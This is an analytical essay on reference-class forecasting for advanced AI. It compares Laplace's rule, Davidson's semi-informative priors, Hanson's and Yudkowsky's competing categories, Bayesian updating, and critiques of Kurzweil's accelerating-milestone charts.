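If an event has not occurred in any of $n$ past cases, the rule gives it a probability of $1/(n+2)$ in the next one. A forecaster would need at least 99 such cases to put the chance below 1%. Hanson put the chance of a single AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful below 1%, so most of his confidence must have come from something other than his three growth transitions.

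The rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, that the trials don't influence one another, and that every possible value of that chance was equally likely beforehand. The last assumption strongly affects the result when there are few cases. Before the first trial, for example, the rule gives any event a probability of one half.

### What counts as a trial

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, started by applying Laplace's rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The field of AI dates from a conference at Dartmouth in 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. If each year is a trial, the chance of success in the next one is 1/66. The chance of failing for 16 more years is

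$$\frac{65}{66}\times\frac{66}{67}\times\cdots\times\frac{80}{81}=\frac{65}{81}\approx 0.80$$

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

But someone who used the same rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. With two-year trials the figure would have been 83%, and with one-month trials 99%. All three forecasts are absurd, and they differ only because the decade is divided into trials of different lengths.

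Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, removed this dependence on the length of a trial. They imagined a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If the decade is one trial, the chance of another quiet decade is 2/3. If it is ten trials, the chance is 11/21, and as the trials get shorter it approaches 1/2. Their solution was to drop trials and suppose that events arrive at some unknown average rate. They started from a prior (a set of beliefs held before seeing the evidence) that is the same whether one measures time in days or decades, and added one imaginary success to make the calculation work. After $S$ events in $T$ years, the chance of none in the next $t$ years is

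$$\left(1+\frac{t}{T}\right)^{-(S+1)}$$

For AGI this gives $(1+16/64)^{-1}=0.80$, the same as Laplace's rule with yearly trials. Once a record contains many trials, dividing them more finely hardly changes the result. Sevilla and Erdil warned that their formula works badly when the record is much shorter than the period to forecast, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait. They also advised against counting the first event if the record starts with it, since a list of great plagues that begins with a plague, for example, was bound to contain at least one.

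The formula does not specify what to measure. AI research since 1956 can be measured as 64 years, as a number of researchers' careers, or as a number of doublings in computing power. These measures have grown at very different speeds, so they lead to different forecasts.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson thought the main fault in Laplace's rule was the 50% chance it gives to the first trial, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. He replaced it with a first-trial probability of $1/N$, chosen by looking at reference classes. After $n$ failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

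$$\frac{1}{N+n/v}$$

Here $v$ is the number of "virtual successes". The higher it is, the less new evidence changes the original estimate. If $N$ is 100 and there have been 50 failures, the estimate falls from 1/100 to 1/105 with $v=10$ and to 1/600 with $v=0.1$. Davidson found both changes unreasonable and mostly used $v=1$, which gives 1/150. A forecaster who is confident that the reference classes resemble AGI should use a higher value if those classes also agree with one another.

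With $v=1$, the chance of at least one success in the next $t$ trials has a simple form:

$$\frac{t}{N+n+t-1}$$

Laplace's rule is the case where $N=2$, and gives 16/81, or 20%. If $N=300$, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%.

Davidson's central estimate for the first-trial probability was 1/300 a year. He thought the most relevant reference class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so he drew a conservative estimate of 1/300 from it as well as an optimistic one of 1/50. He got an upper limit of 1/130 from technologies that transformed work and society, assuming there have been two so far. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any year. This class had the best data, but he thought it was the least informative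 about AGI.

He used the remaining class, the transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, to check the method. If each of ten such projects has a high first-trial probability, the method predicts an implausible number of revolutions in the next decade. This suggested an upper limit of about 1/100 for that probability.

He then changed what counted as a trial. One version counted each 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He chose a percentage because nobody knew even roughly how much research AGI would take, so going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 might matter as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so trials in AI were happening unusually fast. Another version counted each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used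 to develop a single AI system. That amount was growing even faster than AI research.

| What counts as a trial | AGI by 2036, low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting failures only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Some of the rise in the bottom row comes from a later starting date. In that row's central and high estimates, Davidson gave half the weight to counting failures only from when enough computing power to run a human brain became affordable. For his overall forecast, he gave the three kinds of trial equal weight and set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. This gave an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, and other choices he found plausible gave between 1% and 18%.

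Sevilla and Erdil thought this approach was solid where reference classes offer useful background, but found the choice of $v$ less well motivated. That choice matters little for the yearly version, where halving $v$ to 0.5 lowers the central estimate from 4.2% to 3.6%. In *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), Hanson complains of mathematical papers that scatter key assumptions throughout the text, so that even readers who trust the algebra have to search for them. The most important assumption here, the first-trial probability, is easy to find, but Davidson thought all four of his arguments for choosing it were fairly weak. Moving it from 1/50 to 1/3000 lowers the yearly forecast from 12% to 0.5%.

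### Years or doublings

The choice of unit matters even more for Hanson's category of growth transitions. His record begins with the arrival of humans two million years ago and contains two later transitions, to farming and to industry. That averages one transition per million years, or a probability of about 0.01% per century.

But there has been roughly one transition for every eight doublings of output. At 15 years per doubling, eight doublings take 120 years, so another transition is likely within about a century.

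We can put both counts through Sevilla and Erdil's formula. With two transitions in two million years, the chance of another in the next hundred years is about 0.015%. By Hanson's count, the record up to 2000 holds nearly 26 doublings, more than nine of them since the last transition, and a century of 15-year doublings adds 6.7 more. The formula then gives

$$1-\left(1+\frac{6.7}{25.7}\right)^{-3}\approx 50\%$$

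The events and the formula are the same in both calculations, but one answer is more than 3,000 times the other.

The past gives some help in choosing between them. If transitions were equally likely in every year, the chance of two both falling in the last 7,000 years of a two-million-year record would be about 1 in 80,000. Measured in doublings of output, the transitions are spaced quite evenly. Calendar years are therefore a very poor unit for this category, but doublings of output are not necessarily the right one, because anything else that sped up along with output, such as growth in the number of people alive to have ideas, might fit about as well.

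Davidson faced a milder version of this problem when he considered the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. Counting each year since then as a failed attempt cuts his estimate from 4.2% to 0.22%. He thought this gave far too much weight to ancient years, when technology hardly changed. When he instead weighted each year by the growth of the world economy, the estimate was 2.7%.

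Even with doublings as the unit, the next transition can be "overdue" only if growth modes tend to last for a similar number of doublings, and two completed modes are very little evidence of that. If each doubling instead has the same chance of bringing a transition, nine doublings without one do not make a transition in the tenth more likely. They are slight evidence that transitions are rarer than they seemed.

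### Jumps per year and jumps per unit of progress

Counts of sudden jumps across many technologies also give very different answers depending on whether they are measured per year or by their share of progress. AI Impacts found that large, robust jumps occurred in the average trend at a rate of 0.1% a year, or about 2% over 20 years, but accounted for 14% of the average trend's progress.

Suppose a metric rises by one unit a year for 860 years and then by 140 units in a single day. A year picked at random has about a 0.1% chance of being the one with the jump, which comes to about 2% over 20 years. But a level picked at random from 1 to 1,000 has a 14% chance of being one that the metric passed on that day. The 2% is the relevant kind of estimate for whether AI will make a large jump in the next 20 years. For whether AI will pass a particular level of ability in a jump, when it does pass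 it, the relevant figure is the 14%.

Applying the second figure to human-level AI requires assuming that the human level is not a special point on the scale, neither just above a natural barrier nor far from one. The figure also needs adjusting for how AI Impacts chose its trends. If Sempere's correction, from 32% to roughly 10%, applies equally to the share of progress, the 14% falls to about 4%.

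AI Impacts' data also give a rate per data point, but using it here would be a mistake, because publishing AI scores more often doesn't make a century's worth of progress more likely to arrive at once. On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps. If an AI benchmark had a new record every month, it would have 240 in 20 years, and the chance of at least one such jump would come out at $1-0.986^{240}$, or about 97%. But the historical records were typically years apart, which left much more room for a large change between one and the next.

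### How wide to make the category

Forecasters with so few cases may be tempted to widen the category until they have enough to count, even if the added cases are less like the new one. Davidson, for example, had plenty of data on mathematical conjectures, but they are rather unlike AGI.

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between the narrow class and the wide one. Statisticians often combine them by partial pooling, which moves the average of a narrow class toward the average of a wider one. The weight on the narrow class is

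$$w=\frac{n}{n+s^2/t^2}$$

where $n$ is now the number of cases in the narrow class. The variance within classes, $s^2$, measures how much individual cases differ from the average of their own class. The variance between classes, $t^2$, measures how much the true averages of different classes differ from one another. (In this formula, $s$ and $t$ are standard deviations, not counts of successes and years.) The formula weighs two sources of error. The average of $n$ cases is off by chance, with variance $s^2/n$, and the wide average is off because this class really is different, with variance $t^2$.

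Suppose a government is planning a new kind of power station. Four earlier first-of-their-kind power stations went over budget by 90% on average, while large construction projects in general went over by 30%. Individual projects typically differ from their class average by 60 percentage points ($s$), and class averages differ from one another by 30 ($t$). Then $s^2/t^2 = 3{,}600/900 = 4$, and the weight on the narrow class, the four power stations, is $4/(4+4)$, or one half. The forecast is an overrun of 60%. With only one earlier power station the weight would be 20%, and with 36 it would be 90%.

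Laplace's rule is a case of the same formula. It mixes the observed frequency with a starting guess of 1/2, and gives the observations a weight of $n/(n+2)$. Davidson's central estimate for calendar years mixes 64 years of failure with a starting guess of 1/300. The failures get a weight of only $64/(64+300)$, or 18%, so his forecast depends much more on the reference classes than on the history of AI.

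For growth transitions, the variances are hard to estimate. Hanson's three speedups were so similar in size that the variance within the class seems tiny. If we assume that the averages of comparable classes differ by about three halvings of the doubling time, his three cases get more than 99% of the weight. But DeLong's later figures for prehistoric population make the three speedups much less alike, which lowers the weight to 57% even though their average is almost the same. The three halvings are also only a guess, because nobody has a collection of similar classes from which to measure $t^2$.

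### Updating on the new case

A base rate is only a starting point, and Bayes' rule describes how to adjust it when there is evidence about the new case. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence if true})}{P(\text{evidence if false})}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Evidence that would be equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should change nothing.

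Davidson used this rule to adjust the weights on different first-trial probabilities. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 thought that 1/100 and 1/1000 were equally plausible. The chance of getting through 64 years without AGI is 61% under the first and 94% under the second. By 2020, the odds between them would therefore have moved from 1:1 to 61:94, giving weights of 39% and 61%. The change is modest because neither probability made early success likely. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is a good reason to doubt very confident forecasts of its early arrival, but not to think it has almost no chance of arriving soon.

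The robust jumps that AI Impacts counted generally came after fairly steady progress. If steady progress is about as common before a jump as it is elsewhere, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the steady progress of AI is little evidence that it will not jump.

A better sign would be a threshold like the one aircraft had to pass before they could cross the Atlantic. Suppose half of the technologies that jumped had such a threshold, and so did a tenth of those that didn't jump. The likelihood ratio is 5. If AI has a threshold of this kind, a starting probability of 14% becomes 45%, because multiplying odds of 14:86 by 5 gives 70:86. A starting probability of 4% becomes 17%.

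When the base rate is this uncertain, it helps to do the calculation from both ends of the range. Here the two answers are still far apart, so the forecast depends heavily on which base rate the forecaster trusts. With a likelihood ratio of 100, the answers would be 94% and 81%, and the choice would matter much less. The forecaster must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If AI is in the category because it has a threshold, the threshold is already part of the base rate.

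Davidson meant his 8% as a starting point of this kind, and he deliberately left out everything about what AI systems can do. As a partial correction, he calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance of its arriving by 2036 would fall to 4.6%. Other forecasters now think it much more likely that AGI will arrive soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power are in the 2030s, while the median in a large survey of experts was 2047. These forecasts use different definitions of AGI, so the comparison with Davidson is rough.

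To raise the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.6% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 21. The abilities of recent AI systems may well be about 21 times as likely if AGI is close as if it isn't. But forecasters have to judge this from how AI works because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, there are no resolved forecasts to check it against.

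## When the same event fits several categories

Before forecasters can work out a base rate, they have to decide which cases to count, and every event belongs to many classes at once. The logician John Venn gave an example in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). If John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, both figures apply to him, and they lead to opposite advice about whether he should live there.

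The two figures don't even narrow down the chance that a consumptive Englishman will improve. Imagine that 100 Englishmen and 100 consumptives have gone to Madeira, and that ten people belong to both groups. Perhaps all ten got worse, along with 80 of the other Englishmen, while the other 90 consumptives all improved. Or perhaps all ten improved, along with 80 of the other consumptives, while the other 90 Englishmen all got worse. In both cases, 90 of the 100 Englishmen got worse and 90 of the 100 consumptives improved, which matches Venn's figures.

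The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class. In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), he advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. An insurer should judge a forty-year-old with tuberculosis by others of that age with the disease, if there are enough of them, rather than by forty-year-olds in general. If statistics exist only for two overlapping classes, like Venn's, Reichenbach thought mathematics could not settle the matter, and he advised finding more cases that belong to both.

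Choosing the narrowest class with reliable statistics works well for insurers, who have plenty of cases and can keep narrowing the class until the numbers run low. It fails for an event without precedent. The narrowest class containing an AI that redesigns itself has no past members, so the forecaster has to widen it, and there are many ways to do that. One could add farming because it sped up growth, or the origin of life because it began a new way of producing complex things. Neither resulting class contains the other, so neither is narrower. Both are also too small for reliable statistics, since it takes about a hundred cases to measure a frequency near 50% to within ten percentage points, and there aren't a hundred events like these.

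Statistics can also go out of date, as the August 2025 essay *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* points out. For instance, the success rate of start-ups in 2010 describes founders who had no AI to write their code. A mathematician replied that AI had sped up their own work by 1.25 times at most. If so, the old figures would still have been a decent guide for people like them.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too" (2007) that the problem of choosing a category affects the other main accounts of probability as well as the view that a probability is a frequency. One account divides the possibilities into equally likely cases, but there is usually more than one way to divide them. Another measures how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, so the answer depends on which evidence is included. A third treats probability as the tendency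 of a set-up to produce a result, and someone has to decide which details belong to the set-up. Hájek allowed that the problem goes away if people may hold any degrees of belief that are consistent with one another, but that gives no guidance about what to believe. Requiring beliefs to match known frequencies brings the problem back, because we then have to choose which frequencies to use.

Hájek suggested treating every probability as conditional. On this view, Smith has one chance of improving given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, but no unconditional chance. This removes the question of which figure is the true one, but it doesn't tell Smith which to use when deciding whether to go. Similarly, Hanson and Yudkowsky could each be right about what follows from his own category and still not know what to expect from AI.

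### The categories for advanced AI

Yudkowsky proposed a category in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, but only to show how easy it is to make one up. He grouped self-improving AI with the origin of life, which began natural selection, and the arrival of human minds, which could design things deliberately. He classed all three as enormous changes in the workings of optimisation, the search for designs that achieve something. From this, he concluded that people who expect things to go on much as before will look "pathetically overconservative".

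A commenter on Hanson's June 2008 post proposed a category of takeovers by new replicators, or things that get copied. The commenter thought using farming and industry to forecast AI was like using gold and lead to predict the properties of neutron stars. The idea for the category came from the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who suggested that the first organisms stored hereditary information in clay and that DNA later replaced it. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in the 1980s that culture was overtaking DNA in the same way, and that machines would complete the takeover. On this view, it matters little which humans profit from AI first, because better machines will soon displace them all.

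In January 2010, the LessWrong user taw grouped belief in the Singularity, an explosion of machine intelligence, with other beliefs that a new world is coming, and gave this class a success rate of 0%. The best-known recent category is general-purpose technologies. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, and describes it as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

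| Category | Who proposed it | Past members | What it implies for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth transitions | Hanson | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | Output doubles every week or two, and the gains spread fairly widely |
| New kinds of optimisation | Yudkowsky | Origin of life, human intelligence | A sharp break with the past, possibly with a single winner |
| Replicator takeovers | A commenter on Hanson's post | DNA replacing clay (a hypothesis), culture overtaking genes | Machines displace humans, whoever builds them |
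| Beliefs in a coming new world | taw | Failed prophecies, such as the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel | Nothing much happens |
| General-purpose technologies | Narayanan and Kapoor | Electricity, the internet | Large effects that take decades, with people in control |

taw's category contains beliefs, while the others contain events. The failure of past prophecies is a reason to distrust people who announce a new world, but it says nothing about what a superhuman AI would do if someone built one. The figure of 0% also depends on where one draws the line. Several readers objected that the Industrial Revolution did produce a new world, and that some of the people who built it saw it coming. Hanson commented that the argument needed an explicit dataset of earlier long-range forecasts about science and technology, with a record of how they turned out.

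Yudkowsky's category depends just as much on where he draws its boundary. In his reply, Hanson pointed out that one can describe most biological and economic growth as optimisation. Yudkowsky therefore had to judge which changes in optimisation were basic enough to count, and he included human intelligence but left out farming.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain in more detail than the others why the members of their category should behave alike. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the spread of a technology into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, such as a language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Individuals start to use it, and then people and organisations adapt to what it makes possible. Different factors limit how fast each stage can happen. The standard example is the electrification of factories. Electricity did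 little for productivity for almost forty years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign their factories around production lines before they gained much from electric motors.

By this reasoning, faster improvement in AI's capabilities would not bring a matching increase in its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20% in three years. But that use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argued that a long causal chain connects a new capability to its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They explained that they weren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

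*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that institutions may be slow to adopt AI but disputes the reference class. It says social media, search engines and smartphones are better comparisons than personal computers, because they spread widely within years. Its more basic objection is that earlier technologies gave human minds better tools, whereas AI can do the thinking itself. It also argues that reasoning from continuity, taken to its limit, would rule out any change larger than all previous ones.

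That last objection applies only if the forecaster expects the new outcome to be about as large as the old ones. Hanson extrapolated the ratio between one growth rate and the next, so his category implied faster growth than anyone had ever seen. The two essays also differ partly because they look at different periods. According to the reply, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but it focuses more on what AI eventually does. People were still arguing about the category a year after the original essay, and Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, described the fundamental question as whether AI is normal.

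### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky called this kind of argument reference class tennis, because each side answers the other's class with a different one and neither has to concede. He complained that each side can also explain the result afterwards. If one AI suddenly takes over, people will say that it was like the origin of life and unlike farming. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say the reverse. If nothing happens, they will compare the excitement to the prophecies in the Book of Daniel.

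He accepted using reference classes to predict when a student will finish an assignment, which he compared to drawing another ball from a barrel after many similar draws. The earlier balls are as similar to the next one as they are to each other, and roughly the same forces produce them all. He thought that people were citing the method's credibility in such cases to end arguments about AI, where neither condition held.

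Yudkowsky later gave Socrates as an early example of someone doing this. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates observes that the larger comes from the smaller, the weaker from the stronger, and waking from sleep. He infers that things always come from their opposites, so the living must come from the dead, and souls must exist in the world below. His many examples all have the same outcome, but he can't learn anything about souls from them.

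Yudkowsky preferred to reason from causes and make weak, qualitative predictions. In a passage that Hanson quotes, he wrote that he could have a productive discussion with the philosopher Nick Bostrom because they would suppose that someone did a particular thing and work out what would happen. A reader answered that this was just another way to win the argument by choosing a category. It puts AI in the class of things that people understand best by examining details and ignoring how similar things have turned out, and one can also ask how well that approach has worked in the past.

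Hanson thought it was unfair to accuse him of ending arguments. He had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's reasons, and he could warn that a certain kind of argument tends to be weak without refusing to hear it. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually end arguments, but maintained that he had done so in the June 2008 post. There Hanson had told readers to expect excuses for treating AI as an exception, and had suggested that people like detailed arguments because they show off inside knowledge. That makes it hard for anyone to object without seeming vain. Both men agreed that they should openly discuss what each abstraction leaves out and how well it has worked before.

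Hanson and Yudkowsky then disagreed about contact with aliens, another unprecedented event. Hanson thought the obvious reference class was previous contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky replied that one could as easily extend a trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advances, and predict extremely peaceful aliens. Or one could infer that any aliens nearby are environmentalists, since nobody seems to have consumed the stars. Hanson agreed that the stars were relevant but called them weak evidence. Another reader thought they were very strong evidence, because aliens within radio range that consumed stars would almost certainly have left visible gaps. If the chance of seeing no gaps is 1% with such aliens nearby and 99% without them, the intact stars shift the odds against such aliens by a factor of 99. Evidence that strong would matter much more than the choice between the other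 two classes.

Hanson had a more general answer for people who rejected his category. When the commenter proposed replicator takeovers instead, Hanson said that a good statistician collects all the relevant data and then finds out which parts can be ignored without changing the result, rather than choosing the right data at the start. He therefore thought it more useful to tell him what he had left out than to tell him to throw something away. The commenter denied asking him to discard anything.

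This is good advice when there are enough cases to analyze statistically. With four or five, the forecast depends mostly on people's opinions about which cases are relevant. Another commenter pointed out that for every reason AI is special among historical events, there is a reason a growth transition caused by AI is special among growth transitions.

### Naming the method

Because people used "outside view" loosely, Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 that they drop both that term and "inside view" and name the exact method they had used. He liked most of the methods themselves. He argued that once someone says "reference class", listeners will naturally ask which class it is and why it is the best one.

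An exchange in the comments shows the benefit of naming the members of a class. One forecaster distrusted an argument that AI had recently reached the intelligence of an insect and that human-level AI might therefore be close. He cited the class of intelligent people who had already thought this about earlier systems. Bostrom had written in 1998 that computers reached roughly insect-level intelligence in the 1970s, Moravec had made a similar comparison in his book *Mind Children*, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had built a research programme around it. Another reader could check these examples, which would have been impossible if the forecaster had only said that the argument failed "on the outside view". The reader thought that Bostrom's remark was probably just a quip, and the forecaster agreed that it might be.

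Yudkowsky predicted that people would relabel whatever they were doing as reference class forecasting. To prevent this, he suggested treating a forecast as an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another.

The rule works for homework, but it favors loose categories. The origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence have so little in common that AI could hardly differ more from either than they do from each other. Yudkowsky's own category therefore passes more easily than a much tighter one would. The rule has to count only differences in features that affect the outcome, and identifying those features is the original problem.

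A milder proposal in the same discussion was to keep the term but say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", which would at least remind people that there are others.

### Weighting several classes

A forecaster who can't choose between classes can use them all. If class $i$ gives a probability $p_i$ and the forecaster trusts it with weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to one, then

$$P = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

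A forecaster might ask whether a single group will end up with nearly all the power if AI transforms the world. One group came out far ahead in one of three earlier cases (the arrival of humans, farming and industry), so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 2/5. It happened in both of Yudkowsky's two cases, which gives 3/4. If the forecaster also counts twenty general-purpose technologies, none of which had this result, that category gives 1/22. Weighting the three categories equally gives about 40%. Putting 80% of the weight on general-purpose technologies and splitting the rest equally gives about 15%.

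The result therefore depends heavily on the weights, and there is no neutral way to set them. Even the effect of equal weights depends on how people drew the categories. Splitting general-purpose technologies into electrical and digital ones, for example, would raise their combined weight from a third to a half. The arrival of humans also belongs to two of the categories, so the calculation counts it twice.

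taw's category doesn't belong in this average at all, because it concerns whether AI will transform the world, not who would gain if it did. The forecaster should multiply the answers to those two questions. If there is a 50% chance that AI transforms the world, the 40% becomes a 20% chance that it does so and leaves one group with nearly all the power. Some games of reference class tennis would end if the players noticed that their classes were answering different questions.

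Narayanan and Kapoor warn against a different sort of compromise. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo and several colleagues, describes AI speeding up its own development and soon far exceeding human abilities. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, looking for a middle ground between this scenario and the view of AI as normal technology may produce an inconsistent mixture, because the two rely on different accounts of cause and effect. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if they are wrong, they will be entirely wrong.

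When categories imply very different outcomes, there is good reason not to plan for the average. If one category implies that AI will reshape the economy in three years and another implies thirty, the average is sixteen and a half years, which neither category gives any reason to expect. Forecasters can still weight the categories, because a weighted probability describes uncertainty about which account is right and doesn't blend the accounts.

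### Features that matter in every class

A commenter on taw's *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* recommended intersecting the classes to get a smaller and more relevant one. Only the arrival of humans belongs to both Hanson's class and Yudkowsky's. One group came out far ahead in that case, and under Laplace's rule of succession, one success in one trial gives a probability of 2/3. This is close to Reichenbach's advice about John Smith, but Reichenbach wanted the forecaster to find more cases in the overlap, and here there is only one.

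A forecaster can instead pool the events from all the categories and look for features that go with particular outcomes. One group gained nearly everything from the origin of life and from the arrival of humans, while the gains from farming, industry and electricity spread more widely. Hanson's idea that gains spread when innovations leak to other groups fits electricity as well as the other four events, since people copied power stations as they had copied farms and steam engines.

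Five events are too few to make this convincing. Leakage was one of about fifteen factors on Hanson's list. Suppose that none of them really mattered and that each was present or absent in each event at random. Any one factor would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five outcomes, so the chance that at least one of them did would be

$$1-\left(\frac{31}{32}\right)^{15}\approx 38\%$$

Another explanation fits equally well. In the two lopsided cases, improvements passed mainly by inheritance, and in the other three they passed mainly by learning. AI improvements could spread both ways, since a program can copy itself whole while its competitors learn how it works. We can't tell from the old cases which would matter more.

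### Forecasts that separate the classes

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish between estimating one person's probability and estimating many people's at once, and argue that the reference class problem is easier to resolve in the second case. Suppose two hospitals use different models to estimate the risk of illness for the same thousand patients, and the average estimates are 20% and 40%. After a year, the number who have fallen ill can't be close to both 200 and 400, so at least one hospital will have to correct its model. If there were only one patient, with estimates of 20% and 40%, that patient falling ill would only double the odds in favour of the higher figure.

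Advanced AI is a single case, so testing the categories requires smaller forecasts that will resolve soon and on which the categories differ. Suppose one category gives a 10% chance that most large companies will reorganise around AI within five years, and another gives 40%. If the companies do reorganise, the odds shift towards the second category by a factor of 4 (40/10), and if they don't, the odds shift towards the first by a factor of 1.5 (90/60). The forecaster can then use the result to adjust the weight on each category, which is better than setting the weights by personal preference.

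The forecasters have to agree beforehand on what would count as evidence for each view. Narayanan and Kapoor have taken part in several attempts to find indicators that could decide between their view and that of *AI 2027*. They also plan to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into an early warning of when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. But they expect AI's effects to be slow even if it improves quickly, so they don't think new capabilities count against their view. They also told readers who were disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 not to treat it as support for that view. The speed of adoption is a fairer test, as are their two predictions that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

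Some of the categories lead to almost the same near-term forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor told the *AI 2027* forecasters that 2027 would look much like 2025. Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful without warning, could also follow years that looked ordinary to most people, so a quiet year hardly changes the odds between these two views. Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether competing AI developers would be able to use one another's improvements, which people could observe much earlier.

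## How a category is stretched too far

A category is stretched too far when its members don't share the features that would make their outcomes informative about the new case. This can happen because someone picked the members for fitting a pattern, because the members are sound but too unlike the new case, or because whatever produced the pattern has changed. A forecaster can often see that a category is weak before any of its forecasts come due.

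### Milestones on a straight line

The inventor Ray Kurzweil began *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) with charts of major events from the origin of life to the computer. They plot how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiples of time. The points lie close to a straight line, and the gaps between events shrink from billions of years to a few decades or less. Kurzweil saw one accelerating process behind both evolution and technology, and expected it to lead to an explosion of machine intelligence in about 2045.

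The physicist Theodore Modis had collected the data, and he explained his method in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). His first list contained 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the choice might be biased, so he gathered twelve lists from other sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. He added a list of his own and pooled all 302 dates. He sorted the dates into time buckets that were longer for earlier periods, choosing the sizes so that each bucket held one cluster. The clusters gave him 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet.

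Modis assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The change from milestone $i$ is then

$$\Delta C_i = \frac{I}{\Delta T_i}$$

where $I$ is the importance and $\Delta T_i$ is the wait. By this measure, an event followed by another after 50 years brought a hundred times as much change as one followed by another after 5,000. The apparent acceleration therefore depends entirely on how closely the list-makers spaced their events.

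People list recent events more finely because they remember them better. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) admitted that fading memory could by itself explain the whole pattern. Someone had told him to include Facebook because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison, or anyone living a thousand years from now, would agree. His list has separate milestones for the discovery of DNA's structure and the internet, which are 45 years apart. But it uses a single milestone, dated to 430 million years ago, for the Cambrian explosion and the first trees, insects and reptiles, which span some 200 million years. Of his twelve outside sources, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, which is partly why Modis added his own list.

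A made-up list shows how easy it is to get a straight line. Suppose a historian names one event from 1,024 years ago, one from 512 years ago, one from 256, and so on. The wait after each event is half its age $a$, so

$$\Delta T = \frac{a}{2}, \qquad \log \Delta T = \log a - \log 2$$

On logarithmic axes this is a perfect straight line, but it reflects only the historian's habit of paying less attention to events further in the past. A historian with the same habit in the year 1000 would have drawn the same line, ending in the year 1000. On his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly made this point about Kurzweil's chart, writing that growth on this kind of graph will always seem to become infinite "just about now."

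Real lists give lines nearly as straight because the two axes measure overlapping stretches of time. The wait until the next event can't be longer than the time until the present, so no point can lie above the diagonal. A point can lie far below it only if two events happened close together long ago, and Modis's buckets merge such events into one milestone. Of the 27 waits between his 28 milestones, 26 are between 35% and 75% of the earlier event's age.

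Merging many events into one milestone can also hide a slowdown. Modis's first milestone is the Big Bang "and associated processes", but physicists distinguish many stages in the first second alone, and the intervals between those stages got longer. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, treats the development of the early universe as a separate pattern that slowed down over billions of years.

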